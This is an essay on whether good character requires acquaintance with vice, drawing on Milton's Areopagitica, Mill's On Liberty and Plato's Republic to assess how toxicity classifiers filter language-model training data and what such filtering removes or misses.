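# Whether good character requires acquaintance with vice, and what this means for filtering AI training data

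## Kinds of acquaintance with vice, and how training text is filtered

Moral philosophers and theorists of education have long asked how much a person must know, see or feel of wrongdoing in order to be good, and how far parents and teachers should keep it out of sight. Developers of language models, the programs behind AI assistants, now face a similar question when they decide which text their models learn from. Many of them remove text that looks hateful, obscene or threatening.

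Suppose a girl grows up among kind people and never encounters cruelty, in life or in books. Will she recognize it when she finally does, and will she avoid being cruel herself? Similar questions arise when a developer removes every cruel passage from a large collection of text and trains a language model on the rest. Will the model label a cruel message correctly, and will it avoid writing one?

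Some developers deliberately speak of a model's character, though this may seem odd and models are not obviously like people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" in its constitution for them, a document setting out how they should behave. It does so because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given how much human text goes into the training. If so, it matters what that text contains about vice.

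### Four kinds of acquaintance

A person can be acquainted with vice in at least four ways: by knowing about it, observing it, being tempted by it, or practising it. A pupil may have read what bullies do and be able to describe it, watch two boys empty a classmate's bag into a puddle, feel drawn to join in when the others laugh, or bully someone herself. These kinds of acquaintance often occur together, but they don't have to. A small child can watch a humiliation without understanding what it is, and envy can tempt someone who has never seen another person act on it.

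In *City of God*, written in the early fifth century, Augustine distinguished knowing evil things through the intellect from knowing them through experience. He compared the first to the knowledge of a physician, who understands almost all diseases professionally but has suffered only a few. He used the distinction to explain how the saints in heaven can lose all felt experience of their past ills yet still know about them, as they must to be grateful for their deliverance. The distinction holds without the theology, but the comparison with the physician has a limit, because medical knowledge came from patients who had the diseases. Knowing about vice without practising it still seems to require some record of what vicious people do, and a filter may delete such a record.

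### What acquaintance might be needed for

Acquaintance with vice might help a person recognise it, and so tell cruelty from firmness and flattery from praise. It might help them resist vice when someone urges it or when they would gain from it. Or it might be necessary for a person to deserve credit for being good, on the view that honesty in someone who never had the chance to cheat is only innocence.

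An argument for one of these does not establish the others. Even if reading about swindlers makes people better at spotting them, that does not show that the readers will stay honest when they get a chance to cheat, and a few may have learned how to swindle. Even if people who have withstood one temptation withstand the next more easily, it does not follow that they are better judges of other people's conduct. The claim that honesty deserves credit only in someone who could have cheated is about the worth of the virtue, and a lender could not use it to predict who is likely to repay.

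Augustine describes a case in which the other two purposes are met without credit. His saints keep a great intellectual knowledge of evil and have become unable to sin. He ties earning merit to the earlier human condition, in which people could sin or refrain, yet he calls the later freedom superior. The four kinds of acquaintance also matter to different degrees for the three purposes. Recognition seems to need only knowledge and observation, whereas the dispute over credit is mostly about temptation.

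### Pretraining and post-training

Anthropic describes the training of its models as two steps. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text split into tokens, which are often only a few characters long. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that followed slightly more probable. Over an enormous number of repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts and manners of speech, including foul ones if the text contains them. The procedure is the same for cruel passages, so training on them makes cruel words more probable in similar contexts. Whether this is more like reading about cruelty or rehearsing it is an open and important question.

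Pretraining alone produces a program that continues text. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* gives the example of a user who writes that work feels overwhelming and asks what to do. A model that has only been pretrained continues the message instead of answering it, because its training hasn't taught it to treat the message as a request. Post-training, the second step, turns the model into an assistant. The usual methods are supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on sample answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

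Filtering comes before both steps. It removes text from the pretraining data so that the model never processes it. A developer who relies on post-training instead lets the model process everything and then corrects its behaviour.

### How a toxicity filter works

Nobody can read billions of web pages, so developers use software to filter them. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found several methods. The crudest is a word list. When preparing text for their T5 model, Google's researchers deleted every page that contained a word from a published list of obscenities. Other developers block whole websites or accept text only from sources they trust.

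A toxicity classifier works on a finer scale. It is a separate and usually much smaller program that learns from texts people have labelled. The best known is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered free since 2017. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used it in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, a large study of how the choice of training text affects models. Perspective learned from online forum comments that annotators had marked for profanity, insults, threats and negative remarks about people's identity. It scores each new text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). The developer chooses a threshold and deletes every document that scores above it, so a lower threshold removes more.

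How much more text a lower threshold removes depends on the collection. Longpre and colleagues applied five toxicity thresholds to C4, a widely used set of English web pages from 2019. A threshold of 0.95 kept about 98% of the data, 0.9 kept 95%, 0.7 kept 86%, 0.5 kept 76%, and 0.3 kept 61%. Jigsaw recommends anything from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. Two developers following that guidance could delete 5% and 39% of C4, so "filtered for toxicity" means little unless the threshold is given.

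Some developers remove a fixed share of documents instead of everything above a fixed score. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open model of the same name, describes training classifiers for nine languages and removing the 5% of documents in each language with the highest scores. This makes the amount of data lost predictable, but it removes the same proportion however clean the collection is. Most filters delete whole documents, but Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

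Filters for dangerous knowledge are different from filters for abusive text. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Instructions for making a nerve agent can be free of abusive language, and most abusive text contains no dangerous knowledge, so evidence about one kind of filter does not carry over to the other.

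Outsiders can seldom tell how developers filtered a leading model's training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, mention no filtering for harmful content, and that recent reports tend to be vaguer than older ones. However, OpenAI states in the system card for GPT-5.6 (2026) that it uses safety classifiers to help prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content.

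### What the classifiers get wrong

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that Perspective's toxicity score measures neither the severity of a text nor the share of annotators who would object to it. Jigsaw scaled the score against a set of texts of which half were toxic, a mixture unlike any real collection. Longpre and colleagues specify that by a "toxic" document they mean one that triggered the classifier, whatever a human reader would think of it.

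Perspective also scores each text in isolation, ignoring who is speaking and to whom. It scores only the first 501 characters, so a developer who submits a whole web page in one piece gets a score for its opening paragraph. Jigsaw also retrained the program without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 of them moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way, so the same threshold can remove different text in different years. Old results will soon be even harder to check, since Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.

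The most important error for this question is flagging neutral text. In Jigsaw's early tests, which Hartmann and colleagues recount, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, probably because classifiers rely on surface features and words for minorities often appear in abuse. Other classifiers make the same error on *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang whose examples are all harmless. The classifier that filtered Dolma, an open training collection, flagged 7.81% of them, and another, HateBERT, flagged 31.16%.

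In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators whether they would remove each of 500 web sentences. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of what four common filters flagged. One such sentence described how an examiner scrapes the skin of a wart to look inside it. The result shows that a flag is weak evidence that a reader would want the sentence removed, but it doesn't estimate the error rate across the whole web. Both annotators were linguistics students, their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance, and the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed.

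A filter that sorts text into safe and toxic has no category for text that discusses vice without promoting it. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, give the example of a medical article on preventing suicide, which a filter may flag because it contains the word "self-harm". They propose a middle category, "topical", for news reports, scholarship and advice about harmful things. Using a language model to classify pages in C4, they found that 2.1% were toxic and 6.8% were topical. Their version of C4 and their definitions differ from those of Longpre and colleagues, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a threshold that deletes 39% of C4 very probably removes a good deal of harmless text and much of the sober discussion of vice. Toxicity filtering affects books particularly. In the Pile, another large collection, Longpre and colleagues found that books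 ranked high for quality but had the highest toxicity scores of any domain, presumably because novels contain strong language and erotic scenes.

Classifiers also make the opposite error and miss cruelty expressed in a civil tone. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services, including Perspective. One of their examples of implicit hate ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming a group. Perspective missed 21% of the hateful texts in a collection of explicit abuse. It missed 75% in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implicit hate, and 55% in a collection of implicit hate written by people.

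The model in the opening example, which has never processed a cruel passage, is therefore idealised. A real filter misses much polite contempt and removes some medical writing, fiction and ordinary conversation among minorities. If a filtered model does badly at some task, the reason may be the loss of this other text rather than the absence of vice.

### Identification and generation

Researchers who study filtered models measure two easily confused abilities. Toxicity identification is how accurately a model labels text as toxic or not. Toxic generation is how often, or how strongly, its own output is toxic. A model might in principle have either ability without the other, and a content moderator should be able to identify toxic text without producing it.

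To test how well models identify offensive text, Longpre and colleagues further trained each pretrained model on texts that people had labelled as offensive or harmless, then tested it on new ones. Even the most heavily filtered model was therefore trained on some labelled abuse before its test, so the comparison measures the difference that pretraining makes after a model has had brief training in the task. To test generation, they gave the models prompts designed to elicit biased or toxic text and counted how many continuations received a high score from Perspective, the classifier that had also filtered the training text. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues criticise this use of the same classifier as circular, because a model that has learned civil-sounding hatred would pass.

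Identification corresponds fairly well to recognising vice. Generation corresponds less directly to resisting it, since a model that produces no abuse may have hardly any to draw on, rather than be declining to use what it knows. Neither measure bears on the question of credit.

### Three positions

Open exposure, which John Milton and John Stuart Mill defended, means that people meet vice and error directly, in the words of those who hold or practise them. A developer does the equivalent by leaving toxic text in the training data. Exclusion, Plato's policy for educating the young, keeps vice out of the material that forms a character or trains a model. Guided exposure shows vice together with an explanation, a judgement or a warning, which a developer can do by rewriting a toxic passage or labelling it as toxic.

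## The case for meeting vice and error openly

The best-known defence of meeting vice and error openly, Milton's *Areopagitica*, began as a protest against a printing law. English printers had worked almost without control since 1641, when Parliament abolished Star Chamber, the royal court that punished illegal publishing. Their output rose from 625 items in 1639 to 3,666 in 1642 (Dobranski, 2012, *Principle and Politics in Milton's Areopagitica*). In June 1643 Parliament tried to regain control with *An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing*. The law forbade anyone to print a book or pamphlet before an appointed licenser had approved it, and it allowed officers to break open doors, seize presses and arrest authors.

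The poet John Milton had published an unlicensed tract in favour of divorce, and in August 1644 a preacher urged both Houses of Parliament to have it destroyed. That November, Milton published *Areopagitica*, a pamphlet in the form of a speech to Parliament, also without a licence. It did not end licensing, and Parliament went on controlling the press until 1695, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

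### Milton's argument from virtue

Much of the pamphlet has little to do with character. In *The Value of Milton*, Leonard divides it into four arguments: that the Catholic Church invented licensing, that readers can put even bad books to good use, that licensing cannot work, and that it discourages learning. The argument about virtue is part of the second, and its premises are as follows:

1. In the fallen world, people know good by way of evil.
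2. Choosing well requires a person to consider vice with all its attractions and still abstain from it.
3. People do not start out innocent. Trial purifies them, and a trial needs something contrary to virtue.
4. Reading is the safest way to survey vice.
5. Licensing books therefore takes away a means to virtue.

Milton supports the first premise with two stories. In one myth, a goddess orders Psyche to sort a heap of mixed seeds, and Milton thinks good and evil are just as hard to separate. In Genesis, Adam tastes one apple and gains the knowledge of good and evil together. Milton suggests that Adam's punishment may have been to know good only by evil.

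The next two premises lie behind Milton's most famous phrases. "Cloistered virtue" belongs to someone who avoids any encounter with vice, as a monk might by staying in his monastery. Milton compares it to a runner who slinks away from the race. "Blank virtue" belongs to someone who rejects vice without knowing the most it can offer. These faults are different, and a person can have one without the other. A former gambler who moves to an island with no casinos knows what gambling offers, so his virtue is cloistered but not blank. His daughter, who grows up there and disapproves of gambling because he does, has a blank virtue, and it will still be blank when she first leaves the island.

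Milton calls the whiteness of "blank virtue" "excremental". Prior, in *John Milton's Areopagitica*, takes this to mean a purity that comes from someone filtering out the evil beforehand. The word could also refer to an outgrowth such as hair or nails, in which case Milton means the whiteness is only on the surface.

Milton asks for two of the four kinds of acquaintance with vice, knowledge and temptation, but he does not ask anyone to practise it. His model is Guyon, the knight who stands for temperance in Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene*. Guyon passes through a cave of riches and a garden of sensual pleasure so that he may see and know, and yet abstain. Milton recalls Guyon entering the cave with a palmer, a pilgrim who acts as his guide, but in the poem Guyon enters alone. Milton has therefore added a guide to an example he uses to argue for unsupervised reading.

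### How well the premises hold

Milton's claim that people know good by evil is true of some goods. Forgiveness makes no sense to someone who has never heard of a wrong, and temperance requires something worth resisting. Courage requires danger, but the danger need not involve vice, since a storm at sea is enough. Affection seems to require none of these. A baby enjoys its mother's company long before it has experienced neglect. A defender of Milton might say that the baby enjoys kindness without having any idea of it, because nothing in its life contrasts with kindness. But the contrast doesn't have to be with cruelty. A child can learn what warmth is by comparing a warm aunt with a reserved uncle.

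Milton qualifies the claim with "perhaps" and ties it to the human condition after the Fall, which suggests that Adam once knew good in some other way. His remark that good and evil resemble each other is easier to defend. A bribe looks like a gift, and malice can pass for frankness. Someone who has heard only of gifts will probably mistake a bribe for one. This is a good reason to know about vice in order to recognise it, but it isn't a reason to be tempted by it.

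The claim that a person must weigh the attractions of vice before rejecting it is plausible for temptations that come up often, but much less so for vices in general. An official who has never thought about what a bribe could buy may be badly prepared when a contractor offers one. But most people have never considered the advantages of poisoning a rich relative, and they are no worse for it. If someone decided against it only after considering those advantages at length, the people close to him would be alarmed that he had considered it so seriously.

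The claim that trial purifies people is partly empirical, and "trial" can mean either testing, as when a goldsmith checks how pure a metal is, or refining, as when he makes it purer. If temptation only tests people, those who withstand it were already good, and exposing others to it will produce failures without making anyone better. Examples of people who met temptation and stayed honest can't settle which it does, because they leave out those who gave way. Milton says that the strictest hermitage cannot make young people chaste if they were not chaste when they arrived. He means this as a criticism of seclusion, but it also implies that something other than trial had already made some of them chaste. His answer is education, and elsewhere in the pamphlet he calls the unwritten laws of "virtuous education" the bonds of a commonwealth.

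He adds that virtue and sin have the same material. Without wine, there is no occasion for either drunkenness or sobriety. A miser who loses his treasure is still a miser, but he formed his appetite before he lost the gold. We can therefore learn little from his example about a boy who never sees gold and may never come to crave it. Filtering is more like the boy's case, because it happens before a model has learned anything.

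Milton also claims that God values the full development of one virtuous person more than the restraint of ten vicious ones. Even if he is right, a legislator has to consider the people those ten would harm, and Milton leaves them out. A later section takes up the separate question of whether tested virtue is worth more than untested virtue.

Books are a safer way to learn about vice than bad company. As Prior says, a reader can examine an evil without living through it. But Milton wants books to be both safe and a trial, and these aims are in tension. A description of gambling too dry to tempt anyone informs readers but hardly tests them, while one that conveys all the excitement may lead some of them to gamble. Some books surely tempt a little and harm few, but that is a reason to choose books carefully, whereas Milton wants people to read "promiscuously", which in his day meant without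 selection.

Milton's case against censorship depends more than it seems to on books being a relatively safe way to meet vice. He insists that people can learn evil without books, in a thousand ways that nobody can stop. If so, people in a censored country still meet plenty of vice on which to exercise their virtue, and it is hard to see what they have lost. His best answer is that censorship removes the least dangerous way of meeting vice and leaves the more dangerous ones.

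### Infection, needless temptation and wasted time

Milton expects opponents to fear that bad books may spread infection, expose readers to needless temptation, and waste their time.

He has several replies to the fear that books will infect their readers. Removing every source of infection would mean removing the Bible, which reports blasphemy and describes the pleasures of wicked men, and the early Christian writers who set out heresies to refute them. Books of religious controversy harm the learned more than the ignorant, and the learned pass the harm on, but banning these books would ruin learning. The licensers would have to read everything themselves, so they would need to be incorruptible. Finally, a ban would deprive wise readers, who can learn from even a worthless book, without helping fools, who stay foolish even with the best ones.

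The point about the Bible works well against a censor who objects to any mention of vice, and equally well against a filter that uses a word list. It has less force against a censor who reads whole books and asks what they recommend.

The point about wise men and fools is the weakest of the replies. It divides readers into two groups that no book can change, and leaves out everyone whom a book might improve or corrupt. Milton's own examples include such readers. He complains that studying Jesuit writings corrupted many English clergymen. He also recalls Jacobus Arminius, a Dutch theologian who set out to refute an anonymous tract and came to agree with it. As Leonard observes, this badly damages Milton's case. Arminius was a learned and sharp-witted Protestant reading other Protestants, and he opened the tract as an opponent, so he should have been safe from it if anybody is safe from bad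 books.

The example of Arminius is less clear than either Milton or his critics need it to be. The tract denied the strict Calvinist teaching that God decides who will be saved without regard to merit. A strict Calvinist would say that Arminius was corrupted, while someone who thinks the tract was right would say that he changed his mind when he met a better argument, as a reader should. The episode establishes that a book can change a well-prepared reader's mind, but whether to call that change an infection depends on which doctrine is right.

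Milton answers the other two fears, temptation and wasted time, by saying that for mature readers such books are like drugs and minerals from which a skilled person can make medicines. This answers the charge that the books are worthless, but it doesn't show that an hour with a bad book is more useful than an hour with a good one, which is the comparison a teacher has to make when choosing readings for a thirty-week course.

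Milton also thinks that licensing books is futile unless the state licenses everything else. Plato wanted officials to approve poems before anyone heard them. Milton replies that they would then also have to approve the songs, dances and guitars in every house. This argument works against a law that claims to reform manners by controlling one influence on people. A family or a school controls many more influences than a licenser does, though never all of them.

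### Where Milton stops

Milton makes an exception to the comparison with drugs for "children and childish men", who lack the skill to prepare these ingredients. He says that others may urge them to abstain, but that no system of licensing can force them to. Throughout the discussion he writes of the "mature" or the "grown" man. In *Of Education*, published in the same year, he would let young men travel abroad at twenty-three or twenty-four to widen their experience and "not to learn principles", which they should evidently have by then.

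He also limits what adults may publish. Near the end he writes that it is better to tolerate many opinions than to compel everyone to hold one, but he excludes "tolerated Popery, and open superstition". He adds that no law can permit what is impious or absolutely evil, whether against faith or morals. He wants to protect "neighbouring differences" on points of doctrine or church discipline. Most commentators take the first exclusion to mean Roman Catholicism. Dobranski thinks it more likely refers to the ceremonial worship that Archbishop Laud had imposed on the English Church under Charles I. On either reading, Milton would ban a large body of religious writing that his neighbours took seriously.

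Milton does not object to punishing a book once it is in print, and recommends "the fire and the executioner" for one that proves mischievous or libellous. Dobranski notes that Milton never explains how to establish that a book deserves this. Samuel Johnson, in a passage that Edward Arber reprinted with *Areopagitica* in 1868, complained that punishing writers only afterwards is like sleeping with the doors unbolted because the law can hang a thief. He added that the punishment may crush the author but promotes the book. Five years after *Areopagitica*, Milton became a licenser himself, for a government newspaper among other things. He may not have been a strict one, since a Dutch ambassador recorded that Milton approved a heretical catechism and defended himself by saying that men should refrain from forbidding books.

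Cambridge University Library's *To Know, to Utter, and to Argue Freely* calls the freedoms Milton sought "partial and restricted". Leonard quotes another critic, Thomas Corns, who says that Milton's arguments point to complete toleration, although Milton stops well short of it. This inconsistency is more troubling than the restriction. For example, if virtue grows by meeting its contrary, an absolutely evil book ought to strengthen it more than a dispute over church discipline, which tempts almost nobody to sin, yet Milton would ban the book and protect the dispute.

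He could have repaired the argument by saying that a trial should suit the strength of the person undergoing it. Coaches and doctors reason this way. But then somebody has to judge the person's strength and choose the material, which looks more like guided exposure than unselective reading.

### Mill's argument from truth

John Stuart Mill published *On Liberty* in 1859, when books no longer needed a license under English law. Some legal penalties for opinions survived, but he worried more about pressure from respectable society. The book's second chapter gives four grounds for free discussion that build on one another.

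Mill argues that a silenced opinion may be true, and that those who silence it assume they cannot be wrong. He considers the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, so they should also be free to suppress a doctrine they sincerely believe harmful. He answers that people have reason to be confident in an opinion if everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has, but not if they assume its truth in order to prevent anyone from trying.

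The second ground is that a mistaken opinion usually contains some truth that the common opinion lacks. Mill's example is Rousseau. Mill thinks Rousseau was further from the truth than most of his contemporaries, but reminded them of the worth of a simple life when they were absorbed in admiring civilisation.

For his remaining grounds, Mill supposes that the received opinion is wholly true. Even then, he says, unless people discuss it "fully, frequently, and fearlessly", they will hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". They first forget the reasons for it, and so tend to give way before the feeblest argument. Eventually they forget what it means, and it loses its effect on their character and conduct. Mill's example is the Christians around him, who sincerely said that the poor are blessed and that one should give one's coat to whoever takes one's cloak, but behaved as their neighbours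 did. He contrasts them with the early Christians, who had to defend their creed against enemies and lived by it.

This comparison is weaker than Mill suggests. People who join a persecuted sect are likely to be more committed than people who inherit a national religion, whatever arguments either group has heard. Mill himself mentions the difference between adopting a creed and inheriting one, and it could explain much of the contrast in conduct. Persecution, and not only discussion, may also have shaped how the early Christians behaved.

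Mill writes that "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He thinks students must hear opposing arguments from people who believe them and defend them in earnest, not just from their own teachers, who will state them in their own way and attach refutations. Otherwise students will never feel the full force of those arguments, and so never understand the part of the truth that answers them. Mill thinks that ninety-nine in a hundred educated people fail this standard, including many who can argue fluently for their own views.

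Mill exempts geometry because all the argument is on one side, so students can learn the proofs without hearing anyone deny the theorems. Morals, he says, are different, because most of the case for any disputed opinion consists in answering what seems to favour another. That is true of capital punishment or the duties of the rich, but less obviously true of the belief that one should not torture animals for fun. A student can understand the reasons for that belief without hearing from a sincere defender of torture, and it is not clear what the defender would add. Mill is writing about disputed opinions, but much of moral education concerns matters that nobody seriously disputes.

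Mill also softens his demand that students hear sincere opponents. If no opponents exist, he says, students must imagine them and supply them with the best arguments that a skilful "devil's advocate" could find. He expects more truths to pass beyond dispute as people improve, and he welcomes this, but he regrets losing the stimulus of opposition and wants teachers to invent a substitute. He admires the dialogues of Socrates because they provided one. If a good imitation will do, opponents need not be sincere. Students need to meet the opposing case at its strongest, and Mill sends them to believers because teachers seldom present it that way. The discussion of guided exposure covers whether teachers can learn to do so.

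Milton and Mill also differ over how well truth can prevail without protection. Milton asks who ever knew truth to lose "in a free and open encounter". Mill calls it a pleasant falsehood that truth always triumphs over persecution, and lists religious movements that rulers destroyed, from Arnold of Brescia's to the Lollards. These claims are compatible, since persecution is not a free encounter, but Mill expects less even of free discussion. He admits that it often makes partisans more extreme, and thinks it does the most good to calmer bystanders who listen to both sides and have no strong stake in the dispute.

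### What would count as evidence

Milton made the argument from truth before Mill did. In *Areopagitica*, he says that a man may be "a heretic in the truth" if he believes a true doctrine only because his pastor says so. He describes a rich merchant who finds religion too much trouble and hands it over to a respected clergyman. Mill's nominal Christians have much the same fault. *Areopagitica* therefore contains two arguments, one about how people become good and one about how they hold true beliefs, and Mill's second chapter develops the latter.

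Milton's and Mill's arguments are different, though both recommend that people meet what they reject. A thief may know every argument for and against honesty, while a cashier who could not answer a clever defence of stealing may still hand over the right money for forty years. Milton would have to explain why her honesty is deficient if she has never felt tempted, and Mill why it is deficient if she cannot defend it. A reader might accept either criticism and reject the other.

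To test Milton's claim, a researcher would need to find people who were alike to begin with, some of whom had met a vice in books or in life and some of whom had not, and compare how they behaved when tempted by it. The researcher would also need to know whether the first group had only read about the vice or had felt tempted by it, since Milton asks for both. If people who had met cheating were better at identifying cheats but no less likely to cheat, that would support the view that acquaintance with vice helps people recognize it, and count against Milton's claim that facing vice purifies them.

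Testing most of Mill's argument would require evidence about understanding, such as whether people who have heard real opponents give better reasons for their beliefs, answer unfamiliar objections, and give up false beliefs more readily than true ones. To test his demand for sincere opponents, one would compare students who heard someone who held the opposing view with students who heard a fair summary from their teacher. Only his claim that a dead belief loses its influence on conduct requires the kind of evidence Milton needs. Neither man had such experiments. They argued from history, scripture and observation of their neighbours, which can make a claim plausible but can't separate the effect of exposure from the character of the people who sought it out.

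The two arguments also differ on what a filter may remove. Mill wants people to hear opinions and the reasons for them. Insults and threats seldom contain either, and they are much of what toxicity classifiers learn to flag. Mill also says that condemning invective and sarcasm would deserve more sympathy if people proposed to forbid them to both sides, and he thinks they do most harm when the strong use them against the comparatively defenceless. A filter that removed only abuse would therefore remove little that his argument protects, but actual filters also remove sober discussion of ugly views, and with it a good deal that his argument does protect.

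Milton's argument gives more reason to keep abusive text in the training data, at least if part of being kind is knowing the pleasure of making a cruel remark and choosing not to make it. But the argument then depends on a language model having something that corresponds to feeling that pleasure. Nothing in *Areopagitica* helps show that a model does, since Milton assumes a reader with passions.

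### Licensers and teachers

An argument against state licensing does not show that teachers shouldn't select what their pupils read. A licenser decides what every adult in the country may read, whereas a teacher decides only what some pupils will read this year, and those pupils can find other books in a library. Teachers also have to select, because nobody has time to read everything, but Parliament could have let printers publish without a license.

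Several of Milton's complaints apply only to the licenser's office. He thinks that no talented person would take such tedious work, that twenty men cannot hold all the judgement of a nation, and that having to seek permission insults a learned author. He asks what advantage a man has over a schoolboy if he has escaped the schoolmaster's rod only to come under the licenser's. This objection to treating grown men as schoolboys has force only if schoolboys are rightly supervised. Mill is more explicit, saying in his first chapter that his principle of liberty applies to people "in the maturity of their faculties" and not to children or young people below the age of adulthood.

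Other parts of the case do apply to the classroom. If virtue needs some trial, a school that kept every trace of vice from its pupils until they left would send them out with the blank virtue that Milton despised. A teacher who presents only the approved view also does wrong if belief needs opposition, even though no law is involved. Mill complains that pupils who learn everything from teachers and books do not have to hear both sides. Teachers therefore have a reason to select what they teach, and to include the strongest opposing case.

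A developer who filters training data resembles the teacher more than the licenser, because the filter doesn't stop anyone from publishing or reading a book. But the developer has more power than a teacher in one respect. A pupil who missed a book at school may come across it as an adult, while a model has no way to seek out what its developer omitted. That material will reach the model only if the developer includes it in later training or it comes up when someone uses the model.

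For that reason Mill's point about fallibility applies to filtering even when no state is involved. The classifiers often flag harmless text. Mill allowed fallible people to act on their judgement, provided they kept the means of correcting it "constantly at hand". For a developer, this would mean keeping the removed text, having people read samples of it, and training a second model with the text left in to find out what the first model lost through filtering.

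## The case for forming character away from vice

Like Milton, Plato thought that a good person eventually has to understand vice, but he thought they should learn about it late and at second hand. He argues this in a short exchange about judges in the *Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. Its main speaker is Plato's teacher Socrates, and most readers take the views Socrates defends there to be Plato's own.

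### The doctor and the judge

Plato's brother Glaucon suggests that the best doctors have treated the most people, healthy and sick, and that the best judges have likewise mixed with every sort of person. In Plato's *Republic*, which Paul Shorey translated in 1930, Socrates answers that the two cases are different:

1. The most skilled doctor has studied medicine from childhood, seen a great many sick bodies, and suffered every disease himself.
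2. His illnesses do not spoil his work, because he treats bodies with his mind.
3. A judge governs souls with his own soul, so wrongdoing would damage the very thing he judges with.
4. A future judge must therefore grow up without doing wrong and without experience of bad characters.
5. This has a cost. Good people are naive when young, and the wicked easily deceive them, because they have no pattern of wickedness in themselves to go by.
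6. A judge should therefore be old, and should have learned late what injustice is, by studying it for many years in other people.

Shorey notes that "late learner" was usually an insult in Greek, and that Plato uses it here as praise. Benjamin Jowett's translation, in *The Complete Plato*, has the judge learn from "late and long observation" of evil in others. Of the four kinds of acquaintance with vice, Plato allows the old judge knowledge and observation but not practice, and he doesn't mention temptation here.

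At the fifth step, Plato concedes that sheltered people will at first be worse at recognising vice, which is what critics of a sheltered upbringing usually set out to prove. He accepts this because he thinks it is temporary. To refute him, a critic would have to show that sheltered people are still gullible after years of watching others, not just at eighteen. Similarly, a model that identifies toxic text poorly just after filtered pretraining might still learn to identify it well in later training.

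A judge has to detect wrongdoing and decide how bad it is. The third step is stronger for the second task, which a history of wrongdoing seems more likely to distort. A retired forger may be excellent at spotting forged signatures, but he may also have stopped thinking forgery matters much, or assume that everybody does it.

The third step does not fully support the fourth. A person can see wrongdoing without doing any, just as a doctor can visit the sick without catching every disease. To justify keeping the young judge away from bad people altogether, Plato also needs the claim that young people become like those around them. He argues for something close to this when he discusses children's stories.

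The comparison with doctors also fits badly with the passage just before it, where Socrates praises Asclepius, the legendary founder of medicine, for refusing to prolong the lives of people whose bodies were diseased throughout. Socrates' ideal doctor has had every disease and does not have a very healthy constitution, so Asclepius might well have refused to treat him. Socrates also doesn't explain why a doctor should study the sickest bodies if he will turn such patients away, though the doctor might need to know them to tell which patients he can cure. The inconsistency weakens the portrait of the doctor more than the argument about the judge, which depends on what wrongdoing does to a soul.

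### Whether the vicious can recognise honesty

Socrates adds that a vicious person can never know both vice and virtue, whereas a naturally good person will, with education, come to know both. A cunning man who has done many unjust things looks clever among people like himself, because he is on his guard and judges them by the patterns in his own soul. Among good people he looks stupid, because he is suspicious at the wrong times and can't recognise a sound character, having no pattern of one in himself. He still passes for wise because he meets more bad people than good.

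The obvious objection is that the good young person also lacks a pattern, in his case of injustice. If he can learn about injustice by studying other people, the cunning man should be able to learn about honesty in the same way. One reply is that a good standard can be used to judge its opposite as well as itself. Aristotle later observed, in *On the Soul*, that a carpenter can test both straight and crooked lines with a straight rule, but neither with a crooked one. However, a carpenter can see the line he is testing, while a competent swindler hides his dishonesty.

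Plato's remark about the company the cunning man keeps suggests a better reply. Suppose he meets ten people, eight of whom would cheat him. If he distrusts all ten, he is right about eight, but he never learns that the other two are honest because he refuses to do business with them. Someone who trusts all ten loses money but learns which eight are cheats. Trusting people produces evidence about them that distrust often prevents. This argument supports a weaker claim than Plato's because it concerns a habit of suspicion, which an honest person can also acquire after living among thieves.

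Experiments on lie detection bear on the question, though they test whether people can spot a false statement, not whether they can recognise an honest character. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* reports that participants who lied more were also more suspicious of others. A computer model that ignored the participants' own behaviour separated lies from truths better than they did. These results resemble Plato's man consulting his own soul, although the participants also underused statistical cues, which may explain part of the model's advantage. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, a situation that induced distrust led people to misjudge those telling the truth and did not make them better at catching liars.

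Research on prisoners gives mixed support to Plato, who expects bad people to misjudge others by being too suspicious. *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment with 80 maximum-security inmates and 60 people from the community. In groups of six, participants took turns speaking for about 20 seconds, giving a real or false opinion on a controversial topic, while the others judged whether they meant it. The inmates were less accurate, and the more callous and deceitful inmates were less accurate still. But the inmates, like the other participants, tended to believe what they heard. In some earlier prison experiments, which fit Plato's account better, inmates expected lies and caught them well but did not do well with true statements.

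The experiment with 140 participants also can't show that bad character causes bad judgement, since it only measured which traits and scores occurred together. Inmates with earlier convictions were slightly better at detecting lies, which suggests that experience of crime may teach something. In the community group, people who lied convincingly were also somewhat better at catching liars. *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* mentions an earlier experiment with the same result and two others, using less interactive tasks, that found no link. Plato could accept that good liars are better at catching liars, since he grants that the cunning man does well among his own kind. Lying well at an experimenter's request also doesn't indicate a dishonest character.

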